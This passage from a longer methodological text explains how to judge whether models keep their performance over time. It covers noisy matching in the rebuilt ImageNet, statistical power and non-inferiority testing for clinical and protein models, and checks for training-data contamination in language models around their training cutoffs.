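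The third experiment is the most convincing. Engstrom and colleagues kept only the candidate images that at least two of four reserved annotators had accepted, then used five other annotators to match selection frequencies. If the measured frequencies were exact, the starting pool would make no difference to the matched set. The matched sets from the filtered and unfiltered pools had almost the same measured selection frequency, but models scored about 3 points higher on the one from the filtered pool.

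The original readings are better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size. The deficit hidden in them was only about 2 points, less than half of what the new annotators found. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the gap in averages can't be converted directly into lost accuracy. For example, if half of the annotators never selected anything, the gap would halve, but the models' accuracy on the images would stay the same.

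### Correcting for the noise

Engstrom and colleagues estimated in three ways how models would have scored if the new set had truly matched the old one. The simplest is standardisation, as in the parcel example. They grouped the images by how many of the 40 annotators accepted them and reweighted the new images to the old set's mix. Unlike local and distant parcels, these groups come from noisy readings, so the noise biases this estimate too, though less than with ten annotators. The remaining gap in accuracy was 8.5 points when they used five of the readings, 7.3 with ten and 5.7 with all 40.

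Their second method, the jackknife, extrapolates this trend to an unlimited number of annotators. It recomputes the adjusted accuracy with one annotator left out at a time and estimates the bias as

bias = (n − 1) × (average with one left out − estimate with all n)

Leaving out one of the 40 annotators lowers the adjusted accuracy by about 0.03 points. The jackknife multiplies this drop by 39 to estimate a bias of 1.1 points, which reduces the gap from 5.7 to 4.6 points. This method assumes that the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of annotators. The estimates rose slightly faster than this assumption implies, so the jackknife probably corrects too little.

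For the third method, they modelled the true selection frequencies directly. They assumed that each annotator accepts an image independently with probability s, that s follows a mixture of three beta distributions in each set, and that a model's accuracy changes smoothly with s. They fitted these curves to the readings and averaged the accuracy curve over the old set's distribution of s. This reduced the accuracy gap from 11.7 ± 1.0 points to 3.6 ± 1.5.

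| Correction | Remaining gap in accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 11.7 |
| Reweighting by 40 readings | 5.7 |
| Jackknife | 4.6 |
| Model of true frequencies | 3.6 |

Reweighting alone needs the fewest assumptions and removes just over half of the gap. The figure of 3.6 depends on more assumptions. It changed little when Engstrom and colleagues used fewer annotators or more flexible distributions, but it also assumes that annotators are interchangeable, which is doubtful. Some annotators accept nearly every image and others hardly any, which adds noise that the model leaves out. Engstrom and colleagues expect that accounting for this noise would explain more of the gap.

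The correction also weakens one part of the earlier argument about overfitting. The slope of new accuracy against old accuracy fell from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09, so there is no longer good evidence that better models gain more on the new images than on the old ones. They still gain as much, so there is no sign that tuning has stopped helping.

### What could explain the rest

Some of the remaining 3.6 points may come from a second effect of selection. To get a high score, an old image had to satisfy both the original annotators and the rebuild's annotators, whose standards were slightly different, while a new image had to satisfy only the rebuild's annotators. Engstrom and colleagues describe this possibility but couldn't measure it without knowing more about the original annotation. Overfitting and real differences between the photographs may also contribute.

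Later researchers examined ImageNet's labels, which allow only one correct answer per image even though many photographs show several objects. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) added more valid labels to the rebuilt set and found that models consistently did better on images with a single label. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) compared 315 models on the old and new sets. Their accuracy fell by about 6 to 14 points under the usual scoring, but by 0 to 11 points when any valid label counted as correct. When the score also included whether a model found an image's other valid labels, the fall was 0 to 6 points.

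Selection frequency could easily miss a difference in how many objects the images show, because annotators were told to accept an image whatever else was in it. A photo of a goldfish bowl on a cluttered desk can have a high selection frequency for "goldfish", but a model that answers "desk" still gets it wrong.

*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption* concludes that accuracy fell largely because models were scored against a single label per image. This effect can't simply be added to the 8.1 points that Engstrom and colleagues attribute to matching, because the two together could exceed the whole loss. Applying both corrections to the same models would show how much they overlap. The extra labels also need to be equally complete for both sets, since labelling the new images more generously would narrow the gap by itself.

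Anzaku, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Re-assessing accuracy degradation*, found that the accuracy gap shrank substantially when they took the models' uncertainty into account. This finding helps users who can set aside images for which a model's predictions are uncertain, but it doesn't restore the lost accuracy for those who need an answer for every image.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) presents a new annotation of the old set's 50,000 validation images, with multiple labels and revised class definitions. It reports that errors in the old labels carry over into test sets derived from the old set. A comparison between an old and a new test set therefore depends on the quality of both.

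The models' weakness on the new images is still real. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues trained five people to classify the images and compared them with the best models of 2020. On the 590 classes of objects, human accuracy was 4% higher than the best model's on the old set and 11% higher on the rebuilt one. Models seem to lose more accuracy than trained people do on the less clear images. The new set contains more of these images because of how they were matched, but a model will still be given images like them in use.

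### A rebuilt test set as a control for time

Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet with photographs from within about two years of the old ones and found a loss of 11.7 points in accuracy, so most of that loss can't be due to the passage of time. If a tester had found the same loss with photographs from 2018, they would naturally have blamed changes in phones, cars and cameras.

This suggests a control for any test on newly collected cases. The tester builds two new sets with the same annotators and rules, one from the old period and one from the recent period. If a frozen model scores 76% on the original test, 66% on the new set from the old period and 61% on the new set from the recent period, 10 of the 15 points lost appear without any change of period. Those 10 points come from the rebuilding or from overfitting to the original test. The 5-point difference between the two new sets estimates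 the effect of time.

That estimate can still be biased if the two candidate pools differ. If recent uploads include fewer suitable photographs, noisy matching will lower the average suitability of the recent set more than that of the other set. The tester should therefore measure suitability again in both finished sets and compare the results before running any model.

A biased rebuild is less of a problem for choosing between models, because they all face the same harder images.

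### Matching patients and documents across years

Engstrom and colleagues point out that the same bias arises whenever researchers match on noisy estimates. Their example is repeating a drug trial and matching the new participants to the old ones by age. Matching by age causes no trouble because ages are normally known exactly, but a severity score based on a short examination is noisy, more like an estimate from ten annotators.

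Let r be the reliability of the score, the share of its variance that comes from real differences between patients. If severity and the errors in the score roughly follow normal distributions, with the same spread in both years, matching leaves a real difference of

(1 − r) × (difference in average severity before matching)

Suppose average severity was 50 in 2015 and 40 in 2025, and r is 0.8. A hospital picks patients from 2025 so that their scores match those from 2015. Both groups now have an average score of 50, but the average true severity in the later group is 48, because more of its high scores are overestimates. If each point of severity raises the odds of death by 5%, a difference of two points lowers them by about 9%. Fewer of the later patients will die, even if the risk at each level of severity hasn't changed. The hospital might credit better care, or conclude that a model trained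 in 2015 is out of date.

Researchers have used tumour grade to balance groups of prostate-cancer patients, which could cause the same problem if pathologists grade with error. Matching documents by difficulty could also cause it. If three readers rate each document and the simple model with a = b = 2 applies, the weight on the target is only 3/7, or 0.43, so the matched documents will resemble the later pool more than the earlier set they are supposed to match.

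A tester can check for this by matching the groups on some of the readings and comparing their averages on the rest. If the averages differ, the match has failed. Equal averages are weaker evidence of a good match, because two groups can have the same average but different shares of very easy and very hard cases.

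## Claims that a medical or biological model has held up: how much evidence stability needs

In most of the cases so far, researchers found that performance had fallen and had to work out why. When they report that performance has not fallen, we need to ask whether their test could have detected a fall.

Olson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Development and temporal validation of a clinical nomogram to predict delayed discharge*, studied patients who had weight-loss surgery at a US military hospital. Their nomogram, a chart that turns a patient's findings into points and the total into a risk, predicts whether a patient will stay in hospital for more than one day. It uses five yes-or-no findings, such as whether the operation took more than 150 minutes. They measured performance with the C-index, which is the same as AUROC when the outcome is yes or no.

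| Cohort | Patients | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 83 | 0.783 | 0.684 to 0.882 |
| 2023 (used to build the nomogram) | 122 | 0.770 | 0.687 to 0.852 |
| 2024 | 76 | 0.873 | 0.791 to 0.955 |

Olson and colleagues write that these results confirm the nomogram's "temporal robustness and generalizability". But the 2022 patients came before the ones used to build it, so only the 76 patients from 2024 test how it performs on later patients.

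The 2022 result is also very imprecise. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard errors are 0.051 for 2022 and 0.042 for 2023, and the standard error of the difference is

√(0.051² + 0.042²) = 0.066

The nomogram's AUROC was 0.013 higher on the 2022 patients, with an interval from 0.116 lower to 0.142 higher. The data are compatible with a loss of about 0.12, which would mean an AUROC of 0.65. For 2024, the interval is from 0.013 lower to 0.219 higher, so a large loss of discrimination is unlikely.

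The 0.770 is too high because it comes from the patients used to fit the nomogram. Olson and colleagues estimate a corrected value of 0.74. The possible loss in 2022 is about 0.09 relative to that corrected value.

Their other evidence of stability is weaker. They chose a new risk threshold for each cohort (0.49, 0.56 and 0.52), so the sensitivity of 0.87 and specificity of 0.78 in 2024 don't show how the model performs with a fixed threshold. They also took a non-significant calibration test (P = 0.17) as a sign of good calibration, but a small sample often gives a non-significant result even when calibration is poor. The same two surgeons operated in all three years, with the same recovery protocol, so the nomogram was tested under little change in care.

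### The smallest drop a test can detect

The power of a test is the probability that it finds a change of a given size if the change is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a drop to count as statistically significant at the 5% level, the measured drop has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. If the true drop is exactly that large, chance will push the measured one below the line half of the time. The true drop has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger for 80% of measurements to clear the line:

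smallest detectable drop = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error of the difference = 2.8 × standard error of the difference

For a model with accuracy p and two separate cohorts of n cases each, this is

2.8 × √( 2p(1 − p) / n )

With an accuracy of 85% and 400 cases in each cohort, it is 2.8 × 0.0252, or about 7 percentage points.

| Cases in each cohort | Smallest detectable drop from 85% |
| --- | --- |
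| 100 | 14 points |
| 400 | 7.1 points |
| 1,000 | 4.5 points |
| 2,500 | 2.8 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points |

Halving the smallest detectable drop takes four times as many cases. A large cohort can't make up for a small one. With 10,000 earlier cases and 400 later ones, the smallest detectable drop is still 5.1 points.

For the nomogram, the smallest detectable drop in AUROC is 0.18 with the 2022 patients and 0.17 with the 2024 patients. The test used by Olson and colleagues could therefore reliably detect only a fall from 0.77 to about 0.60 or lower. Even with unlimited patients from 2024, the smallest detectable drop would be 0.12, because the 2023 score has a standard error of 0.042.

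### When ranking holds and probabilities don't

A small cohort can still reveal a large change. In *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients*, Zhan, Yang and Wang (2026) built a model that predicts which patients will be very thirsty after an operation, using six inputs that include blood loss and the length of the operation. They developed it on patients treated at a hospital in Nanjing from January 2023 to March 2024, holding back a random 278 for an internal test. They then tested it, unchanged, on 152 patients from April to August 2024.

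| | Internal test | Later patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.905 | 0.881 |
| Calibration slope | 1.05 | 0.58 |
| Thirsty patients flagged | 86% | 96% |
| Other patients flagged | 19% | 43% |
| All patients flagged | 55% | 70% |

With a slope of 0.58, the predictions are much too extreme. If the model gives one patient nine times the odds of another, the actual odds differ by a factor of only about 3.6. The drop in the slope is nearly four standard errors, so the 152 patients were enough to show that calibration had failed. The AUROC fell by 0.025, with an interval from a loss of 0.087 to a gain of 0.038, so the same sample was too small to show that discrimination had held.

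Zhan and colleagues treat the calibration failure as a central result and conclude that the model's probabilities aren't ready for use without recalibration. They also avoid recalibrating the model on the 152 patients and then reporting a better score on the same patients.

Their explanation of what stayed the same is less convincing. They compared the six inputs and the frequency of thirst between the two periods one at a time, found no significant differences, and took this as a sign that the patient mix was generally stable. Yet the share of patients the model flagged rose from 55% to 70%, a change of about three standard errors. A frozen model gives the same output for the same inputs, so the inputs must have changed in some way. Perhaps long operations and heavy blood loss occurred together more often, or the hospital recorded something differently. A hospital can detect such a change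 by comparing the model's outputs between periods, even before it knows any outcomes.

### Testing for non-inferiority

An ordinary significance test assumes that nothing has changed, and this assumption is kept if the study is too small to disprove it. A non-inferiority test assumes instead that there has been an important loss of performance, which a small study will usually fail to disprove.

Ma, Chai and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *RegimeFormer*, used such a test on a model that predicts how replacing one amino acid in a protein affects what the protein does. They compared its predictions with assays, laboratory experiments that each measure many such replacements in one protein. The score for an assay is the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects, which is 1 if both put the replacements in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The test has four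 steps:

1. Choose the score and the non-inferiority margin before seeing any later results. The margin here was a loss of 0.05.
2. Freeze the model and test it on the earlier and later assays. The average correlation was 0.591 on the earlier ones and 0.585 on the later ones.
3. Calculate the change and its 95% confidence interval. The change was −0.006, with an interval from −0.020 to 0.007.
4. Compare the lower end of the interval with the margin. Since −0.020 is above −0.05, the data rule out a loss as large as the margin, and the model passes.

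If the interval had run from −0.07 to 0.03, the result would have been inconclusive. An interval from −0.03 to −0.01 would have meant a real loss that was too small to matter by the chosen standard.

The other two models had no margin. For illustration only, the table shows what would have happened with a margin of 0.05 in AUROC.

| Comparison | Change | 95% interval | Result with a margin of 0.05 |
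| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nomogram, 2022 against 2023 | +0.013 | −0.116 to 0.142 | Inconclusive |
| Nomogram, 2024 against 2023 | +0.103 | −0.013 to 0.219 | Passes |
| Thirst model, later patients against internal test | −0.025 | −0.087 to 0.038 | Inconclusive |

The thirst model's probabilities would be wrong even if it clearly passed on AUROC, so a hospital that acts on them also needs a margin for calibration.

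The number of cases needed follows from the same formula as before. A model whose true accuracy has not changed has an 80% chance of passing when the margin is 2.8 standard errors of the difference. At 85% accuracy and a margin of 5 points, that requires about 800 cases in each cohort. If true accuracy has fallen by 1 point, only 4 points of the margin are left, and the same chance of passing requires about 1,250 cases in each cohort.

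Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, because any interval will pass if the margin is wide enough. Someone who had already seen the nomogram's 2022 result could pick a margin of 0.12 and declare success, which would make the test impossible to fail.

A margin can be fixed early and still be poorly chosen. The main text of *RegimeFormer* gives no reason for choosing 0.05. On the paper's main benchmark, the model leads Kermut, an established competitor, by 0.036, so it could lose that whole lead and still pass. The result is better than the margin required, since the interval rules out an average loss of more than about 0.02.

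### What the average doesn't show

A pass applies to the average over assays, and Ma, Chai and colleagues point out that individual assays can get better or worse. Suppose there are 100 later assays. The correlation rises by 0.02 on 80 of them and falls by 0.11 on the other 20. The average change is

(80 × 0.02 − 20 × 0.11) / 100 = −0.006

which is the published figure. The 95% interval would run from about −0.016 to 0.004, so the model would pass, although it got worse by more than twice the margin on a fifth of the assays. A laboratory that works on one of those 20 proteins would get little comfort from the average.

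More assays would narrow the interval around the average without changing the spread. Testers should therefore also report the spread and the share of changes that exceed the margin. Readers should interpret that share carefully, because measurement error in the correlations will by itself push some assays past the margin.

The later assays may also resemble the earlier ones, because a laboratory can publish a new assay of a protein that researchers have studied for decades. In separate tests, the model kept about 82% of its usual performance on proteins it hadn't seen in training, 62% on unseen protein families and 38% on proteins with little similarity to any in the training data. These losses are far larger than 0.006, so the result over time is likely to hold only while new assays cover about the same range of proteins as the old ones.

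### Prostate samples from 1998 to 2015

In the preprint *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology*, Ji, Zelic and colleagues (2026) used a much larger test set and tried to remove several artefacts. Their model, GleasonAI, grades prostate cancer from scanned images of needle biopsies. They tested it on 10,366 samples from 1,028 Swedish patients. The samples dated from 1998 to 2015, and the model is recent, so the test mainly measures whether it can read old archives. It is weaker evidence of how the model will perform on future samples.

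The score is a weighted kappa, which measures agreement with a pathologist on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Large disagreements count for more than small ones. Ji and colleagues used four controls:

- One pathologist graded all the samples in the analysis by the 2014 rules. This removes changes in grading rules since 1998 and differences between pathologists.
- They scanned every slide with the same model of scanner, which removes changes in scanning equipment.
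- They resampled the biopsies so that each period had a similar mix of grades. The model agrees with the pathologist most often on benign samples and the highest grade, so a period with more of these would otherwise look better.
- They repeated the analysis with samples from Malmö only. This removes changes in how many samples came from each region and its laboratories.

Over five periods, from oldest to newest, kappa was 0.83, 0.86, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.87. Comparing only the first and last periods puts the oldest 0.034 below the newest, with an interval from 0.092 below to 0.024 above. Fitting a line through all five scores, weighted by precision, uses the data better. It puts the oldest period 0.018 below the newest, with an interval from 0.059 below to 0.022 above. Any steady trend is therefore probably small, but the result would narrowly fail with a margin of 0.05, because the interval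 extends to 0.059 below.

The Malmö analysis, a control that removes a possible bias, gave scores of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.86 for three periods, so the slight trend disappeared. But it was much less precise, with only 771 samples compared with 8,868 in the main analysis. The difference between its first and last periods has a standard error of 0.044, so the smallest detectable drop is about 0.12.

Each patient contributed about ten samples, so both sets of intervals are too narrow if Ji and colleagues resampled individual samples instead of whole patients.

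Some artefacts remain. The researchers excluded poor-quality slides, so if old slides had faded more often, the old ones left in the test were the best preserved. The oldest samples had also been in storage longest, so the effects of storage can't be separated from those of the laboratory methods of their time. Matching on a pathologist's grade also relies on a noisy measure, as matching did for the rebuilt ImageNet.

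The best evidence for stability comes from a comparison with two other models. Ji and colleagues trained grading models on top of two general-purpose pathology image encoders, UNI and Virchow2, using the same data as GleasonAI. All three models did about equally well on recent samples, but the two based on general encoders got steadily worse on older ones. This shows that the test could reveal a decline, which a flat result for GleasonAI alone could not show. It also makes it unlikely that the older samples were easier. The comparison was exploratory, however, and would be more convincing with intervals for the difference between the models in each period.

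### Many cohorts, many comparisons

Five periods can be compared in ten pairs. If a tester makes k independent comparisons at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

If performance has not changed, the chance that at least one independent comparison shows a significant drop or rise at the 5% level is 23% for five comparisons, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. A tester who searches many cohorts for the worst drop will therefore often find one that is due to chance, as may have happened with the largest drops in the Boston intensive-care data.

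The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, each P value must be below 0.5%, and the smallest detectable drop rises from 2.8 to 3.65 standard errors. Detecting as small a drop as before would take about 70% more cases.

Comparisons that share a cohort aren't independent. Testers often compare every later year with the first one. If the first year's score was high by luck, every later year will look worse, and the drops will look like separate pieces of evidence for a decline. A single test for a trend, like the line through the prostate scores, avoids making many comparisons. But it can miss a sudden drop in one period, so a tester who expects a specific disruption, such as a new record system, should plan a separate comparison for it.

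A developer who claims that a model held up in all five later cohorts, and requires it to pass the non-inferiority test in each, doesn't need to correct for multiple testing, because every added cohort makes the claim harder to establish. But requiring every test to pass lowers the power. If an unchanged model has an 80% chance of passing each test, it has only a 33% chance of passing five independent ones. Raising that to 80% requires about 70% more cases per cohort. The correction is needed if the developer may instead pick out whichever cohort passes, since one lucky pass would then be enough.

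### How many cases to collect

A long-standing rule of thumb is to validate medical models on at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it, and preferably 200 of each for a calibration curve. The nomogram's cohorts were much smaller, with 37 patients who had the outcome and 46 who didn't in 2022, and 39 and 37 in 2024. The later thirst cohort had 77 and 75.

Richard Riley, Gary Collins and other medical statisticians now recommend calculating the sample size for each study instead of using a fixed number. The researcher decides how precise the estimates of discrimination, calibration and clinical usefulness need to be, calculates the number of patients needed for each, and uses the largest. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, so earlier results give a rough guide. The interval for the nomogram's AUROC was 0.198 wide with 83 patients,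 and narrowing it to 0.1 would need about 330. The interval for the thirst model's calibration slope was 0.336 wide with 152 patients, and narrowing it to 0.2 would need about 430.

Such calculations cover a single cohort and account only for chance in which patients are sampled, not for variation between periods. They also don't ensure that there are enough cases to compare the result with an earlier score. Zhan and colleagues would need more than 10,000 later patients to detect a drop of 0.05 in the thirst model's AUROC with 80% power, because the internal test on 278 patients is so imprecise. About 700 patients in each test set would be enough to detect the same drop. A developer who expects to check a model in later years should therefore hold back a large enough test set at the start.

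## Language models on questions written before and after their training cutoff

Holding back a test set for later years works only if the model never trains on it, and developers of language models can rarely guarantee that. These models train on huge collections of web pages, which may include published test questions and their answers. Researchers call this contamination. A model trained on the answer to a question may repeat it without being able to solve a similar one.

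The training cutoff is the date after which no text entered a model's training data, so a question first published later can't have been in it. A tester can therefore group questions by publication date and check whether the model's score falls at the cutoff. A fall has several possible explanations:

- The model memorised answers to the earlier questions. Its earlier score was then too high, and nothing has deteriorated.
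- The later questions depend on facts that the model never learned, such as the result of a recent election. This is a real loss for anyone who asks about current events.
- The later questions are harder, as the portraits from around 1978 seem to have been.

The choice of questions can rule out some of these. A programming problem normally contains everything needed to solve it, so ignorance of recent events shouldn't matter. New questions about old facts serve the same purpose. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B, a small model that anyone can download, on 8,950 clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that aired after its cutoff. The model got 65% right, slightly less than on older clues, so memorised clues can explain little of its score. Claude Opus 4.8 got 95% of 300 clues from the same later seasons right, but this is weaker evidence because the model is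 much newer and may have trained on them.

### Programming problems and their copies online

In March 2023, an informal test of OpenAI's GPT-4 on very easy problems from the programming site Codeforces found that it solved ten out of ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, followed this up with 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the September 2021 cutoff of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 1,378 from after it. They also used puzzles from the mathematics site Project Euler, and neither model solved any published after the cutoff.

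Those later problems may have been harder. Roberts and colleagues therefore counted how often each problem was mentioned on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If memorisation helps, a model should do better on problems with more copies online, but only if those problems date from before the cutoff. The table shows how GPT-4's odds of passing a Codeforces test case changed with each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number of mentions.

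| Problems | Change in odds | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the cutoff | +4.5% | +3.9% to +5.1% |
| After the cutoff | 0.0% | −1.4% to +1.4% |

A general rise in difficulty would lower the later scores, but it wouldn't explain why the link with GitHub disappeared.

The intervals are probably too narrow, however, because the regression treats a problem's test cases, sometimes more than 500, as independent. If each problem had 50 tests and the correlation between their results was 0.5, the standard errors would need to be about five times as large. The interval for the later period would then run from about −7% to +7%, and the difference between the two periods could be due to chance.

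The problems themselves also seem to have changed. The typical input in the public test cases was 18 characters long before the cutoff and 38 after it. The models were no better at recalling the titles of problems with more copies on GitHub, although one might expect them to be if they had memorised the problems.

### LiveCodeBench

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a benchmark that grows over time. It collected 511 problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024 on the sites LeetCode (235), AtCoder (267) and Codeforces (9). Each problem is labelled with its contest date, so a tester can score a model only on problems newer than its training cutoff. Each model wrote ten programs per problem, and its score is the share of programs that passed every test.

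Scores fell most for a 33-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in September 2023. It solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September. GPT-4o's score also dropped on LeetCode problems published since November 2023, its official training cutoff.

DeepSeek's scores are unlikely to have fallen because the problems got harder. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and several other models showed no comparable fall over the same months. All the models' scores were also fairly stable on AtCoder, as one would expect if DeepSeek's training data contained many LeetCode problems but few from AtCoder.

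The size of the fall is less certain. There were only about 18 LeetCode problems a month, so a monthly score near 60% has a standard error of up to 12 points. The same DeepSeek model averaged about 16% on all the problems from September onwards, so its near-zero score in September looks partly like bad luck.

Chance could more easily explain the drop for Codestral, a model from Mistral. It scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. If the problems were spread evenly over the months, the standard error of that difference is up to 4.4 points. The 8.2-point drop is less than twice that, so it is weak evidence of memorisation.

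### When the score doesn't fall

In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) challenged the method. The language model o4-mini wrote 1,643 questions based on theorems in mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025. Eight models with training cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025 answered them. On average, accuracy was 2.19 points higher on questions from papers dated after a model's cutoff than on questions from earlier papers, with an interval from 0.61 to 3.78.

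That interval assumes 16 independent results, one for each model in each subject. But all eight models answered the same questions, so a batch of easy recent papers would raise all their scores together. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recent papers may include more trivial results.

They then blanked out terms in the abstracts of 400 of the papers and asked three models to fill them in. This time, accuracy was lower on papers published after the cutoff, by 0.7, 1.5 and 2.3 points. With five blanks per paper, these differences have standard errors of about 2 points or more, so they could all be due to chance. Three older models had larger falls, of 3.5 to 5.3 points, on abstracts from an earlier collection. New papers also use new terms, so even a real fall could occur because the subjects are unfamiliar, not because the models had memorised the older abstracts.

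Their test on LiveCodeBench is more informative. They had o4-mini reword 400 of its problems so that the same solutions still applied, and the clear fall in GPT-4's and GPT-4o's scores on newer problems disappeared. If the models had memorised the original wording, rewording should lower their scores on the older problems and leave their scores on the newer ones unchanged. A rise on the newer problems would instead suggest that rewording had made them easier.

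Zhang and colleagues also chose 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, whose developers publish that data. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affected a given answer. The source paper ranked as the most influential of 10,000 documents for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the questions written from theorems. A model can train on a paper without this showing in its answers to newly written questions about it, so a steady score doesn't prove that the source material was absent from the training data.

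Averaging scores across years can also hide a sudden drop. *InteractBench* (2026) found no such drop for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and three other models on interactive programming problems, but each point on its curves averages all the problems from a given year onwards. Suppose a model scores 80% on problems from each year from 2020 to 2023 and 40% on those from 2024 and 2025, with the same number of problems in each year. The curve would run 67%, 64%, 60%, 53%, 40%, 40%, which looks like a gradual decline. Plotting each year separately would show the sudden drop after 2023.

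### What else changes at the cutoff

The difficulty of competition questions can depend on the time of year. In mathematics, American school students take the AIME in February, and those who qualify take the harder USAMO in March. A model with a cutoff at the end of February would therefore seem to get worse in March even if it had memorised nothing. Comparing the same competition in successive years avoids this problem but does not account for changes in difficulty from year to year.

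Later questions can also be easier. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on software faults fixed after the models' release, possibly because fewer of the later faults were of medium or high difficulty. Such a gain can hide the effect of memorisation.

Older problems have had more time to be copied and to have their solutions published. Memorisation may therefore decline gradually for problems written closer to the cutoff, instead of stopping abruptly there. A tester who compares only the months just before and just after the cutoff may find little difference, even if the model has memorised most of the problems from two years earlier.

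A model's training cutoff is often unclear. Models are trained first on general text and later on more carefully selected data, and these stages can have different cutoffs. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, the first-stage data end in September 2025 and the later-stage data in May 2026 (*Beyond Passing Tests*, 2026). Several Chinese developers state no cutoff. According to *Re-Search* (2026), the developer's documents for DeepSeek V4 Flash indicate a cutoff of May 2025, while a test of what the model could answer put it in July.

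A model's training data on a subject may also end before its official cutoff. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, searched OLMo 2's training data for statements from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The latest they found were from November 2022, about a year before the stated cutoff. A test based on the stated cutoff would count questions from that last year as seen, although the model had not trained on the statements, and would therefore underestimate memorisation.

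Chance is a growing problem in these comparisons because the newest models have the fewest questions written after their cutoff. For a model with a mid-2026 cutoff, a clean test set covers only a few months. Even a null result from a larger window can be inconclusive. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's forecasts for periods before and after its cutoff and found that it did 1.6 points better before, with an interval from 5.3 points worse to 8.5 points better. Topics in the later period may also have been easier, which would offset any advantage from memorisation, so the interval doesn't limit how much memorisation helped.

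Finally, a model with a search tool can look up an answer that appeared after its cutoff. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) asked models to predict scientific results. These are the shares of multiple-choice questions they got right when the source was published after their cutoff:

| Model | No search | Open search | Search limited by date |
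| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 | 57% | 76% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet | 72% | 81% | 70% |

Most of the gain disappeared once the search excluded later pages, so the models had probably found published results.

### Comparing models with different cutoffs

Many of these problems affect every model that answers the same questions. A better design therefore uses two models with different cutoffs. Questions published between the two cutoffs could be in the training data of the newer model but not of the older one, and questions published after both could be in neither. If S(m,c) is the score of model m on cohort c, the difference-in-differences is

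effect = [S(newer, between) − S(newer, after)] − [S(older, between) − S(older, after)]

In this invented example, the older model's cutoff is December 2024 and the newer model's is June 2025. Scores are in per cent.

| | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newer model | 68 | 54 | 14 |
| Older model | 50 | 44 | 6 |

The newer model scores 14 points lower on questions written after its training cutoff than on those written before it. The older model could not have memorised questions from either period, yet its score falls by 6 points, which suggests that the later questions are harder. The remaining 8 points are the estimated effect of training on material from the first half of 2025. If the questions depend on current events, this effect includes knowledge of those events as well as memorised answers.

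The calculation assumes that, without that material, both scores would have changed by the same number of points. This is doubtful when one model is much better than the other. For example, if harder questions halve each model's odds of success, a score of 60% falls to 43% and a score of 10% falls to 5%. The first model loses 17 points and the second loses 5, so the formula gives an effect of 12 points even though neither model memorised anything. The assumption is more plausible when the models have similar scores. The tester can also split the questions published after both cutoffs into two periods and apply the formula to those, which should give a result near zero.

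*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) shows how often this requirement is not met. In a set of 12 models and 11 benchmarks, 9 benchmarks had no model old enough to rule out exposure. In a larger set of 69 models, only a few old, weak models could be ruled out, and on one mathematics benchmark, two ways of averaging the results gave effects in opposite directions. The estimate was stable only for a benchmark released midway through the range of the models' training cutoffs, where exposed and unexposed models overlapped in ability.

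The design also needs many questions. If the two models in the invented example disagree on 30% of questions, 200 questions in each period give the estimate a standard error of about 5 points, so the smallest effect the test can reliably detect is about 15 points. Reliably detecting the 8-point effect in the example would take about 700 questions in each period.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, compared two models in this way on questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. They told the models to use only what they could have known before January 2023. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

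| | Fourth quarter of 2024 | After both cutoffs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, cutoff given as January 2025 | 0.136 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1, cutoff September 2024 | 0.204 | 0.21 |

Li and colleagues stress the difference of 0.068 between the two models on the questions from late 2024. GPT-5.1 did slightly better than DeepSeek-V3.2 on the later questions, so the difference-in-differences is larger, (0.23 − 0.136) − (0.21 − 0.204) = 0.088. This is good evidence that DeepSeek-V3.2 used knowledge it was told to ignore. Across all nine models in the study, the instruction closed only 48% of the performance gap between questions from before and after the cutoffs, so such instructions cannot replace new questions.

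The estimate of 0.088 is rough because the study has 477 questions from about three years, or roughly 40 per quarter if evenly spread. DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff is also uncertain. Li and colleagues list it as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another, and *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) found no public statement of it. If the true cutoff was later, the training data might cover some questions in the right-hand column.

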